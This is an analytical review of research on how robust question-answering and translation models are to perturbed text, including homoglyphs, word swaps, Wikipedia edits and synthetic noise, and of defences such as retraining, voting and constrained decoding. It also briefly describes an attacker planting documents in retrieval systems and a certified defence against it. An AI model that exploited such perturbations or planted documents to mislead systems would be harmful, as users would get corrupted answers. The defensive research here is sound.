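The obvious defence against a perturbation is to include it in the training text. Winston Wu and colleagues did this separately for homoglyphs, word swaps and paraphrases, in four training settings. The "none" setting leaves all training passages clean, "half" perturbs half of the training examples, and "full" perturbs all of them. "Both" adds the complete perturbed set to the complete clean set, so the model trains on twice as much text.

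They tested every model on fully perturbed passages. These are the error counts, with the errors of the clean-trained model on clean passages for comparison:

| Data and model | Perturbation | Clean text | None | Half | Full | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | Homoglyphs | 1,732 | 4,028 | 1,931 | 1,856 | 2,176 |
| | Word swaps | | 2,981 | 2,858 | 2,941 | 2,876 |
| | Paraphrases | | 1,766 | 1,951 | 1,966 | 1,951 |
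| SQuAD, BiDAF with ELMo | Homoglyphs | 3,732 | 7,879 | 3,115 | 3,794 | 2,911 |
| | Word swaps | | 5,039 | 4,855 | 4,832 | 4,730 |
| | Paraphrases | | 3,737 | 3,706 | 3,656 | 3,723 |
| TriviaQA, BERT | Homoglyphs | 6,089 | 7,608 | 5,908 | 5,880 | 5,963 |
| | Word swaps | | 6,575 | 6,796 | 6,890 | 6,823 |
| | Paraphrases | | 6,120 | 5,924 | 6,007 | 6,081 |

Homoglyphs added 2,296 errors for BERT on SQuAD, and training on half-perturbed text removed 2,097 of them (91%). Word swaps added 1,249 errors, and the same kind of training removed only 123 (about 10%). On TriviaQA, training on word swaps caused a few hundred more errors.

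Training on paraphrases raised BERT's errors on SQuAD from 1,766 to 1,951. This training could have helped only a little, because paraphrases had added only 34 errors without it. The program's paraphrased passages may also have been slightly worse training data than the originals, because about one in six had lost its meaning.

The table doesn't show how well the retrained models perform on clean text, because Wu and colleagues tested them only on perturbed passages. This matters in practice because most of the text such a model receives will be clean. Gan and Ng checked this for paraphrased questions and found a small loss.

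### Why letters can be relearned and words cannot

A passage of 122 words has roughly 600 letters, so a program that replaces a quarter of them makes about 150 replacements, involving at most 52 different letters, counting capitals. Each common look-alike therefore appears several times in a single passage and many thousands of times in training. The word program makes only about 30 swaps in the same passage, and its swaps across all passages involve thousands of different words. A particular swap may appear only a few times in the training set, or only in the test.

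Even when a word swap is frequent, the model can't reliably tell what the original word was. Suppose the training passages contain "forces" 1,000 times and "troops" 300 times, and "troops" is the nearest neighbour of "forces". After the program has swapped a quarter of each, the text contains 250 cases of "troops" that used to be "forces" and 225 that were always "troops". A model that sees only the word "troops" would be right 53% of the time by guessing "forces", compared with close to 100% for a look-alike letter.

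A model might learn from the surrounding words that "troops" in a physics passage was probably "forces" originally. But if the program has changed "1880" to "1881", the surrounding words may not show the original year.

Training on such a passage could do harm. The question is still about 1880 and the passage now gives 1881, but "Prague" is still labelled as the correct answer. Training therefore rewards the model for ignoring the difference between the years, the mistake that Jia and Liang's distractor sentences exploit. Wu and colleagues didn't test their retrained models on distractors, so it isn't known whether training on word swaps makes this fault worse.

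### A clue left in the homoglyph passages

In five of the nine combinations of model, dataset and training setting, a model trained on homoglyphs made fewer errors on homoglyph passages than the clean-trained model made on clean ones. For example, the ELMo model trained on both kinds of text made 2,911 errors on homoglyph passages, while the clean-trained ELMo model made 3,732 on clean ones. Homoglyphs can't make a passage easier to understand, so something else must have reduced the errors.

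One possible cause is that Wu and colleagues never perturbed the answer span. If they treated the training passages the same way, the answer never contained homoglyphs, while most of the words around it did. At a replacement rate of 25%, a stretch of 15 letters has only a 1.3% chance of containing no homoglyphs. A model could therefore learn to look for a stretch of unperturbed text and often find the answer without understanding the question.

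This is a conjecture, but other results fit it. BERT made 1,856 errors when trained and tested on fully perturbed homoglyph passages and 1,966 when trained and tested on paraphrased passages, even though paraphrases hardly affected the model trained on clean text. Word swaps leave a much fainter clue because the swapped words are ordinary English, and training on them helped little. Part of the contrast between 91% and 10% may therefore come from this clue rather than from how easily a model can learn each kind of change.

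The clean-trained ELMo model did worse than it should have, so a second training run might have beaten it even without homoglyphs. That wouldn't explain the gains on TriviaQA, where all three BERT models trained on homoglyphs also beat the clean result.

A new experiment could settle this by perturbing the answer span as well and scoring the model on the position it selects. Comparing answers of different lengths in the existing results would also help, because a long clean stretch stands out more than a single clean word.

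The homoglyph results are also limited because the training and test passages used the same list of look-alikes, so the models needed to learn only that list. Wang and Bansal showed how much such a match can overstate how well a defence works when they moved the distractors that a model had learned to ignore. For homoglyphs on a known list, cleaning the text with a lookup table works just as well and requires no retraining.

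### How much perturbed text a model needs

Wu and colleagues conclude that models need some perturbed training text, but that the amount makes little difference. BERT's results on TriviaQA fit this conclusion, as its homoglyph error counts for the three amounts were within 83 of each other.

It fits the ELMo model badly. Training on half-perturbed text led to 3,115 homoglyph errors, and training on fully perturbed text led to 3,794. The difference of 679 errors is 6.4% of the questions, while chance in the choice of questions would explain only about 1.3 percentage points. It is also more than half of the 1,307 errors that word swaps added for the same model. The "both" setting led to even fewer errors, 2,911.

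The ranking of the settings is also inconsistent across models. "Both" was the best setting for the ELMo model and the worst of the three for BERT, on SQuAD as well as on TriviaQA. Comparing it with the other settings isn't fair, because it gives the model twice as much training text.

Random variation between training runs could explain much of this, since Wu and colleagues report only one count for each setting. Their results support the claim that some homoglyph training is far better than none, but finding the best amount would require several runs per setting.

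They also report no statistically significant results for word swaps, and conclude that changing 25% of the words was not aggressive enough. That is a strange conclusion, since the swaps had added more than a thousand errors for each model on SQuAD. The swaps were strong enough, but training on them repaired very little of the damage.

### Building one answer from three

Instead of choosing one of these models, a system can combine them. Wu and colleagues took the models from the "none", "half" and "full" settings, split their three answers into words, and kept every word that appeared at least twice. They illustrate this token voting with the question whose correct answer is "Orientalism". The ELMo models gave these answers:

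| Perturbation | None | Half | Full | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | here” | Orientalism | Orientalism | Orientalism |
| Word swaps | Orientalism | behaviourism identities | The discourse of Orientalism | Orientalism |

In the homoglyph case, two models are right and outvote the third. In the word-swap case, all three answers differ, so a vote between whole answers would have no winner. Token voting still recovers the exact answer, which only one model gave, because "Orientalism" occurs in two of the answers and every other word occurs once.

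The method returns an empty answer if the models' answers share no words. Suppose three models are asked what city Tesla moved to in 1880 and answer "Prague", "Chicago" and "Graz". No word appears twice, so the method discards all three answers, including the correct one.

It can also cut a correct answer short. If the models answer the question about Maria Curie with "Nobel Prize", "Prize" and "international recognition", only "Prize" remains. The exact-match score is then 0, although one model was right.

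Wu and colleagues don't describe a rule for empty answers. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026), which sorts products by how well they match a search, uses a voting rule that would be easy to adapt. If two of its three models agree, their label wins. If all three disagree, the system averages the probabilities that the models assign to each label and picks the label with the highest average. A reading-comprehension system could likewise average the probabilities of whole answer spans, which would also prevent it from assembling an answer that no model gave.

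### Errors after voting

Wu and colleagues say that voting helped only on TriviaQA. The next table sets the errors after voting beside those of the three models that voted:

| Data and model | Perturbation | Best of the three | Worst of the three | Token voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, BERT | Homoglyphs | 1,856 | 4,028 | 2,509 |
| | Word swaps | 2,858 | 2,981 | 3,329 |
| | Paraphrases | 1,766 | 1,966 | 2,500 |
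| SQuAD, BiDAF with ELMo | Homoglyphs | 3,115 | 7,879 | 3,698 |
| | Word swaps | 4,832 | 5,039 | 4,716 |
| | Paraphrases | 3,656 | 3,737 | 3,839 |
| TriviaQA, BERT | Homoglyphs | 5,880 | 7,608 | 3,935 |
| | Word swaps | 6,575 | 6,890 | 4,982 |
| | Paraphrases | 5,924 | 6,120 | 5,080 |

Their summary leaves out a small gain on SQuAD. For word swaps, voting among the three ELMo models produced 116 fewer errors than the best of them alone, and 14 fewer than the model trained on both kinds of text. The first gain is about one question in a hundred, and another training run could easily reverse it.

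Voting made BERT considerably less accurate on SQuAD. For word swaps and paraphrases, it produced more errors than any of the three models alone. For homoglyphs, it produced 653 more errors than the best model, partly because one of the three was trained without homoglyphs. That model might help with clean passages in a system that doesn't know in advance which kind of text it will receive, but the experiment included no clean passages.

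In the paraphrase test, voting among the three BERT models gave 2,500 wrong answers, though individually the models made only 1,766, 1,951 and 1,966 errors. Ordinary disagreement among the models can't plausibly explain this. If their errors had overlapped as much as possible, at least two models would have been wrong on 1,951 questions. If their errors had been independent, the number would have been about 900. Voting gave 549 more wrong answers than the larger of these figures.

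The extra errors probably come from putting the answers back together. Two models can give different answers that each match a reference answer, while the words they share match none. Splitting "Skłodowska-Curie" at the hyphen and rejoining the pieces with a space also changes the string, and the scoring in this experiment seems to have been strict about such differences. These explanations are conjecture too, since Wu and colleagues don't print any of the answers that voting made wrong.

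### The unexplained gain on TriviaQA

On TriviaQA, voting among three models left 3,935 errors on homoglyph passages, while the single model trained on clean text made 6,089 errors on clean passages. Voting also left fewer errors on word-swapped passages (4,982) and paraphrased ones (5,080). Wu and colleagues don't explain why three models did much better on perturbed text than one model did on the original.

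Part of the difference may be legitimate. The comparison is between three models and one, and voting among three clean-trained models might also have made fewer than 6,089 errors. Token voting also removes extra words, as it did with "The discourse of Orientalism". If many TriviaQA errors were correct names with too many words around them, removing those words would correct many answers.

A simple majority vote is unlikely to have produced the homoglyph result. The three models made 19,396 errors between them. For at least two of them to be right on all but 3,935 questions, the test would need at least 11,526 questions, and even then the errors would have to be distributed in a very unlikely way. Either the test, whose size is unknown, was considerably larger than that, or the word-by-word method produced correct answers to many questions that at most one model had answered correctly.

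The scoring might also be wrong. If the program skipped empty answers instead of counting them as wrong, more disagreement between the models would lead to fewer recorded errors. That could explain the odd result that the most damaging perturbation has the lowest error count after voting. This is a guess, but the number of empty answers would be enough to check it. Until someone publishes it, the TriviaQA result is weak evidence for voting.

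### Newer tests of voting

Newer experiments mostly test voting on unperturbed questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law to 15 language models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

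The majority vote of the 15 models scored almost ten points above their 74.6% average and beat 11 of them. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help because the models fail together is therefore too strong. Voting is a reasonable choice unless you already know which model is best. The same is true of the homoglyph votes on SQuAD.

They also point out that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer. The figure is not evidence of that, because each question had four options, and at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right on $1 - 0.75^{15}$, or 98.7%, of the questions.

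The 87% needs a similar correction. If only one model fails on a question, agreement is automatically 100%. If two fail and guess at random among the three wrong options, the most common wrong answer still gets 67% of their choices on average. The shared errors are probably real, though, since a vote among 15 models with independent errors and this average accuracy would almost always be right.

The number of models that agree can be more useful than the answer they choose, because it helps show how likely that answer is to be right. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) reports the accuracy of 4,857 majority votes on reasoning and question-answering tests. Unanimous votes were right 87.4% of the time, close votes 49.6% and tied votes 40.9%. A system could therefore withhold answers on which its models disagree. An empty answer from token voting could serve the same purpose. However, unanimous votes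 were still wrong about one time in eight, and counting votes cannot identify those errors.

A later method related to token voting gives each voter different text. Search-based systems often pass several documents to a language model, and an attacker may have planted one of them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore split the documents into groups and have the model answer from each group separately. A program counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the frequent keywords. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords, without seeing the documents again.

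That last step avoids the clumsy reassembly in the 2021 method. More importantly, a planted document can affect only one of the votes, whereas a perturbed passage in the 2021 comparison went to all three models. Without an attack, the method answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of documents (one of ten in most of their tests). The method needs several documents that contain the answer, so it can't help with a single perturbed passage.

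### Training on generated questions

Retraining on a particular perturbation requires knowing it in advance. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, tried to avoid this by making the training questions more varied in general. Their network generates question-answer pairs from a paragraph using two sets of random numbers. One influences which stretch of text becomes the answer and the other how the question is worded, so repeated draws give different pairs.

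The network generated 50 question-answer pairs per paragraph in each of three configurations, and simple rules filtered out the worst. BERT trained on the remaining 432,000 pairs and then on SQuAD. Crowdworkers found nearly a quarter of the generated questions incomprehensible and about 30% of the generated answers wrong.

Shinoda and colleagues also averaged the probabilities of three separately trained models. These are some of their F1 scores:

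| Test | BERT | Three BERT models | BERT with generated pairs | Three with generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| AddSent | 62.9 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| AddOneSent | 71.8 | 72.6 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Close paraphrases | 85.7 | 86.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Misleading questions | 50.2 | 53.2 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Questions with keyboard typos | 80.1 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 81.6 |

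Training on the generated pairs improved scores on every test in the table and did not lower them on ordinary questions. Most gains were only one or two points. The largest gain was on Gan and Ng's 56 misleading questions, but it is also the least certain.

Combining three models helped little against distractors, as in 2017. But in the first comparison it never lowered BERT's score, whereas token voting did in the 2021 experiment. This is further reason to suspect the way the 2021 method assembled its answers.

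An earlier generator, InfoHCVAE, raised F1 slightly more on average across the study's 12 special test sets, by 2.4 points compared with 2.0 for the new one. On questions with typos, it brought BERT to 82.8, about the same as the published 82.6 for a model trained on such typos. Varied generated data can thus sometimes match training aimed at one perturbation. On the misleading questions, however, the score with InfoHCVAE was only 53.3, compared with 73.9 for targeted training.

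*Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) also found generated answers useful as a key part of a new training method that improved resistance to adversarial changes. The paper suggests that they help by removing the assumption that each question has only one answer.

### Blurring a word's embedding

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering*, started from nearest neighbours, like the word swaps in the 2021 comparison, but didn't replace one word with another. They picked words at random during training and replaced the embedding of each with the average of its $n$ nearest neighbours:

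$$e' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

About four neighbours worked best. Suppose the neighbours of "east" are "west", "north", "south" and "southeast". Replacing "east" with "west" would make the passage wrong about which way the gate faces. The average of the neighbours is closer to "some direction", which is vague but not false.

The method also penalises the model if the blurred word changes its reading of the sentence too much. Let $C_l$ be the numbers that BERT's layer $l$ computes from the original text after taking the context into account, and $C'_l$ the numbers it computes from the blurred text. Training minimises

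$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l \in S}\|C_l - C'_l\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ is the usual error on the answer, $S$ is a random selection of $k$ layers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The F1 scores were:

| Test | BERT base | With the method | BERT large | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD questions | 87.3 | 88.5 | 93.3 | 91.8 |
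| AddSent | 52.9 | 57.0 | 67.8 | 69.8 |
| AddOneSent | 63.4 | 67.1 | 76.5 | 76.9 |
| Close paraphrases | 85.3 | 86.3 | 91.0 | 91.5 |
| Misleading questions | 56.6 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 80.9 |

The method improved every score for the smaller BERT. For the larger one, it lowered the score on ordinary questions by 1.5 points and raised the AddOneSent score by only 0.4, so most users would probably be better off without it. Blurring only the passage was a better compromise, as it lowered the score on ordinary questions by 0.4 and raised the scores on both distractor tests by about two points.

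Xu and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on the smaller model. Blurring alone raised the AddSent score by 0.1 and the paraphrase score by 0.6. The penalty alone raised them by 1.5 and 0.4, and the two together raised them by 4.1 and 1.0. As in the 2021 comparison, nearest-neighbour noise alone did little. Most of the benefit came from adding the penalty, which trains the model to keep the same what should not change.

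The 4.1-point gain on AddSent was about twice the 1.9 points that Shinoda and colleagues gained from generated pairs. However, the two starting scores differ by ten points, even though both are for the base version of BERT. Shinoda and colleagues list 3,560 AddSent examples for a test built on 1,000 questions, so they presumably averaged over all versions of each passage instead of keeping the worst result. Neither study tested homoglyphs or whole-word swaps.

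### Restricting what a language model may answer

Large language models generate their answers, so they can fail in a way that doesn't affect span-selecting models. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, found that a stray space after "Answer:" can greatly lower a model's score on multiple-choice questions. Their remedy, applied during generation, subtracts a penalty $\gamma$ from the probability of every token that isn't on a list of permitted answers, adds up the results over all steps, and picks the token with the highest total.

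For example, a model might give a probability of 0.6 to the word "The", 0.3 to option A and 0.1 to option B. A penalty of 0.2 lowers the score for "The" to 0.4, which is still the highest. A penalty of 1 lowers it to −0.4, so the system answers A. Since no probability exceeds 1, a penalty of 1 in effect bans every token that isn't an answer option. The smallest Gemma 3 model tested, with 1 billion parameters, improved sharply only at that setting.

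On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, formatting noise lowered this Gemma model's accuracy from 42.99% to 0%. The constraint, together with a prompt that lists the allowed answers, raised it to over 40%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fell from 62.08% to 34.31% and recovered to 56.09%. On MMLU, the Gemma model rose from 0% to 39.02%.

Random guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so the model, which scored 0%, must have written answers that the scoring program didn't recognize as options. The method corrects the form of the answers, and the model apparently already had the knowledge to choose correctly.

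Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly on answers of several tokens, since it picks the tokens with the highest totals and doesn't guarantee their order. BiDAF and BERT already return only pieces of the passage, so restricting the vocabulary wouldn't stop a homoglyph or a swapped word from misleading them.

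## Passages changed by Wikipedia editors

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, where volunteers keep rewriting the same paragraphs for ordinary reasons. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Yulong Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) uses these edits to test reading-comprehension models, whereas nearly all the perturbations described so far came from programs or from researchers who wanted to test a model.

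### From an article's history to a test passage

Wikipedia stores every past version of an article. The method turns this history into perturbed passages as follows:

1. Compare each version of an article with the one before it, and keep the paragraphs that an editor modified. Both the old and the new paragraph must have more than 500 characters.
2. Look for SQuAD's passages among the old paragraphs. If a passage matches several times, pick one match at random. The paragraph that replaced it becomes the perturbed passage.
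3. Keep the perturbed passage if all the reference answers to at least one of its questions still occur in it.
4. Ask the models the same questions about both versions.

The third step checks only whether the answer string occurs in the passage. Suppose a passage gives a city's population as 820,000, and an editor changes this to "950,000, up from 820,000 in 2010". The old answer still occurs in the passage, but it no longer answers a question about the current population. TriviaQA's automatic matching has the same weakness.

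### Average losses of about one per cent

Yulong Wu and colleagues tested 16 encoder models, BERT and close relatives that select a span from the passage. Changes in F1 are relative to the score on the original SQuAD 1.1 passages, so a fall from 90 to 89.1 counts as 1%.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0, answerable | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.60% | −2.76% | +1.71% |
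| BERT large, uncased | −0.35% | −2.51% | −0.24% |
| ALBERT base, version 1 | −1.00% | −2.02% | −0.22% |
| ALBERT xxlarge, version 1 | −0.75% | −3.06% | +0.49% |
| DeBERTa large | −0.52% | −2.20% | 0.00% |

No model lost more than 1.0% on SQuAD 1.1 or more than 3.06% on the answerable questions of SQuAD 2.0. Real edits harmed BERT about as little as the automatic paraphrases in the 2021 comparison, which reduced its correct answers by a net 0.4%.

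Scores on answerable questions fall more on SQuAD 2.0, although these questions are much alike in the two datasets. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 can label a question unanswerable, and a weaker match between question and passage may be enough to make it do so. This would also explain why 10 of the 16 models did better on unanswerable questions after the edits. Tan and colleagues found that BERT also labeled questions unanswerable when they changed the inflections in them.

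Scores also changed little for models that write their answers. Google's Flan-T5 and several open language models mostly stayed within 1.4% of their original scores. The exception was Falcon-7B, which lost 5.38% on SQuAD 2.0.

### Edits near the answer

To find out which edits cause errors, Yulong Wu and colleagues collected 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions that at least one encoder model got right on the original passage and wrong on the edited one. They compared these with 384 questions that every model got right on both. Annotators sorted a sample of the edits by purpose. Most edits in both groups polished the wording or added facts, and the mix of purposes hardly differed between the groups. The size of an edit had almost no connection with whether a model failed.

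The location of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, editors had left the answer sentence untouched in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. This means that the odds of a failure were almost five times as high if an edit changed the answer sentence:

$$\frac{0.655 / 0.345}{0.285 / 0.715} \approx 4.8$$

The result supports the earlier explanation that the 2021 paraphrases were harmless because the program skipped every sentence that contained the answer. But about a third of the failures occurred even though the answer sentence was unchanged.

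Some edits corrected a model's wrong answer for no obvious reason. One question asks for a fourth source of tumour antigens, but the passage mentions only three. BERT first answered with the third source. After an editor extended a list of cancers caused by papillomavirus, BERT correctly gave no answer. The list is unrelated to the question, so BERT's choice was presumably close enough that a small change anywhere in the passage could reverse it.

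### Challenge sets built from failures

To build a harder test, Yulong Wu and colleagues searched for edits that make encoder models fail. They ran all the encoder models on both versions of each passage and counted a failure when a model matched the answer exactly on one version but scored an F1 below 0.4 on the other. They kept only questions on which at least one model failed. They also tried each version as the original and chose the order that produced more failures, so the "perturbed" passage may be the earlier one.

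This produced one set of 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and another of 442 from SQuAD 2.0, of which 226 are unanswerable. The researchers gave both sets to language models that had played no part in the search. An answer counts as correct here if it contains a reference answer anywhere, which is more lenient than exact match. These are some of the scores in per cent:

| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set, original | SQuAD 1.1 set, edited | SQuAD 2.0 set, original | SQuAD 2.0 set, edited |
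|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.16 | 85.90 | 80.09 | 75.11 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.03 | 83.33 | 51.58 | 47.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.61 | 73.93 | 61.31 | 55.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.03 | 81.20 | 76.02 | 66.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.31 | 81.62 | 80.54 | 74.21 |

Every language model tested did worse on the edited passages. Performance dropped more for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than for the 7-billion-parameter one on the first set, but less on the second, so the larger model was not reliably more robust.

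One edit is a natural counterpart to Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. The question asks which chief executive of Goldman Sachs studied at the University of Chicago, and the original passage names Jon Corzine. Editors later added nine other graduates to make the list more complete. One was a chief executive of another firm who had been chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs, so the new text put the company and title from the question next to the wrong man. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 changed their answers to him.

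These losses are compatible with the averages of about 1%, even though they are much larger. GPT-4o lost a net 17 of the 234 questions in the first set, and Llama-3.1-8B lost a net 32. If 5,000 SQuAD questions had an edited passage, and the edits made no net difference outside the challenge set, Llama's loss of 32 would be 0.6% of the total, which is close to the average losses. The challenge sets can't be used to estimate how often an edit misleads a model, because they contain only cases that had already misled one. They do show that newer models share some of the weaknesses of the encoder models.

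### Whether readers could still find the answer

Some of the models' errors may be due to the edited passages themselves. Without seeing the originals, two people answered the questions for 210 edited passages that had caused failures on SQuAD 2.0, and a third settled disagreements. They gave the expected answer in 86% of cases and got about 29 questions wrong.

If the first challenge set has the same share of invalid questions, about 33 of its 234 questions are invalid. GPT-4o lost 17 answers and Llama lost about 33, so passages that no longer support the answer could in principle account for the whole drop in both models.

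This is an extreme case, and the true share is probably smaller. People also miss some reference answers on unedited SQuAD passages, so the edits may not have caused all 29 misses. Yulong Wu and colleagues do not report the same readers' score on the original passages, which would have separated the two causes. The 210 cases were selected differently from the challenge sets, so the 86% may not apply to those sets.

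### Larger losses on harder questions

The same method caused larger losses on seven other datasets, apparently without any selection for failure. These are the average relative changes for 13 open language models with up to 14 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Questions | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no | −3.89% |
| HotpotQA | Combining several paragraphs | −4.71% |
| TyDi QA | Written by people seeking information | −8.62% |
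| AdversarialQA, BiDAF | Written to defeat BiDAF | −11.02% |
| AdversarialQA, RoBERTa | Written to defeat RoBERTa | −11.06% |
| AdversarialQA, BERT | Written to defeat BERT | −12.67% |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | −22.24% |

Difficulty may explain the result on DROP better than the number of facts each question depends on, since a model that only just gets a question right is more likely to fail when the passage changes. Depending on several facts does give an edit more chances to do harm. But HotpotQA questions also depend on several facts, and the models lost less than 5% on those, even though the edits were all in paragraphs needed for the answer.

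Yulong Wu and colleagues conclude that edits significantly impair reasoning of the kind DROP requires. There are several reasons to doubt the size of the effect:

- The change is relative. A model that falls from 45% to 35% has lost 22% of its score but only 10 percentage points.
- The string check works poorly for counts. If the answer is "3" because a team kicked three field goals, and an editor adds a fourth, the check still passes if the passage also mentions a 3-yard run.
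- The test is probably small. Four of the 13 losses are 18.18%, 20.0%, 22.22% and 33.32%, which are almost exactly two elevenths, a fifth, two ninths and a third. Such simple fractions would be an odd coincidence if each model had answered thousands of questions correctly, but not if it had answered a few dozen.

Individual losses on DROP ranged from 7.83% to 43.23%, and both extremes came from small Llama 3.2 models. Edits seem to do more harm on DROP than on SQuAD, but people would need to check the edited DROP passages to tell how much of this is due to the models.

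### Retraining on edits and on synthetic noise

Yulong Wu and colleagues also applied the method to SQuAD's training articles and added the edited passages to the ordinary training data, with 22,033 questions for SQuAD 1.1 and 32,993 for SQuAD 2.0. They retrained six encoder models. These are the F1 scores on the first challenge set:

| Model | Original passages, before → after | Edited passages, before → after | Relative loss from edits, before → after |
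|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.45 → 63.44 | 47.60 → 51.87 | 32.43% → 18.24% |
| BERT large, cased | 83.66 → 80.14 | 70.23 → 67.50 | 16.05% → 15.77% |
| SpanBERT large | 88.20 → 86.60 | 74.77 → 76.05 | 15.23% → 12.18% |
| RoBERTa large | 90.21 → 87.15 | 79.47 → 76.53 | 11.91% → 12.19% |
| ALBERT xxlarge, version 2 | 89.64 → 90.93 | 78.77 → 81.07 | 12.13% → 10.84% |
| DeBERTa large | 92.50 → 91.84 | 78.48 → 81.53 | 15.16% → 11.23% |

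DeBERTa gained 3.1 points on edited passages and lost 0.7 on the originals. DistilBERT's relative drop from original to edited passages shrank the most, but mainly because its score on the originals fell by 7.0 points while its score on edited passages rose by 4.3. By exact match, it answered 6 more questions correctly on edited passages and 17 fewer on the originals. BERT and RoBERTa got worse on both. On the second challenge set, all six models improved on edited passages, and five lost some F1 on the originals.

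Part of this pattern may come from how the questions were chosen. The search picked questions that these models, among others, had got right on one version and wrong on the other. Training the same model again on the same data changes some of its answers at random. On questions picked this way, a change is more likely to make a right answer wrong on the original and a wrong answer right on the edited passage, so scores would fall on the originals and rise on the edited passages even without new training text. A second training run on ordinary SQuAD would have shown how large this effect is, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

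The researchers then tried synthetic noise, which they generated with thirteen programs. Five change characters, for example by imitating scanning errors or swapping letters. The other eight change words by inserting, deleting, splitting, swapping or replacing them. Each program altered 30% of the text, and the researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each kind of noise. Training on synthetic noise generally improved scores on real edits, sometimes by more than training on real edits did. DistilBERT, the weakest model, benefited most, and larger models less.

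This result is surprising because a scanning error has little in common with a sentence added by an editor. Training on any kind of noise might make a model rely less on the exact wording of the passage. But chance changes in the models' answers would also make thirteen unrelated programs all appear to help, so the result needs to be tested on questions that weren't chosen because models had failed them.

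### Misspellings in machine translation

An earlier experiment with translation programs found the opposite. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained a character-level model to translate French, German and Czech into English. To create natural noise, they collected misspellings and other single-word errors from Wikipedia's edit history and language learners' writing, then replaced each word in the test texts with an error whenever they had one for it. This changed 40% to 51% of the words.

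Their synthetic noise scrambled letters or replaced one with a neighbouring key. These are the BLEU scores, which measure out of 100 how closely a translation matches a human one:

| Language | Clean text, clean-trained | Human errors, clean-trained | Human errors, best synthetic training | Human errors, trained on human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 42.54 | 17.42 | 18.71 | 36.00 |
| German | 34.79 | 14.02 | 15.59 | 34.59 |
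| Czech | 25.99 | 10.20 | 10.16 | 21.64 |

Even the best synthetic training hardly helped with human errors, while training on human errors recovered most of the loss. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters. Their synthetic errors included neither kind.

The figures in the last column are somewhat inflated because the training and test errors came from the same collection. That collection has fewer than three errors per word on average, so the model could memorize many of the misspellings. Models trained on homoglyphs in the 2021 comparison had the same advantage.

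Other synthetic noise worked better in translation. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on a mixture of artificial spelling errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. The same training had no significant effect on MTNT, another translation test.

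The translation and reading-comprehension studies used very different "natural" noise, since most Wikipedia edits in SQuAD passages are not misspellings. The disagreement is therefore not simply between the two tasks. Synthetic noise presumably helps with misspellings if it contains similar ones. *perturber* points out that the names of synthetic perturbations can also mislead, since two studies that both report results for "typos" may have made different edits.

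### Distance from the text a model was trained on

Language models learn from Wikipedia, so an edit can also take a passage further from a version the model has already seen. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Yulong Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested whether this matters. They used eight models with public training data, including several from the OLMo family, and measured how similar in meaning each edited passage is to the Wikipedia text under the same title in that data. They excluded every question that a model could answer without the passage.

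The models' accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On SQuAD 2.0, it fell by about 8 points on average for each 0.1 drop in similarity, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. On HotpotQA, it fell by only about 2 points. People answered a sample of the questions from four datasets, and their accuracy did not consistently fall with similarity, so unanswerable questions are unlikely to be the main cause of the models' decline.

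The most dramatic result was on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on some of the least similar. The lower figure is well below the 50% that random guessing would normally score. The researchers had removed the questions that the model got right without a passage, so its earlier answers to the remaining questions were wrong, and repeating them would give a score close to zero. The 12.5% may therefore mean that the model fell back on those answers when the passage was unfamiliar. It could also come from very few questions, since it is exactly one in eight.

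The trend comes from comparing different passages and questions, so it can't prove that unfamiliarity caused the errors. A stronger test would use the same questions for a familiar and an unfamiliar version of one passage, with the same facts in both.

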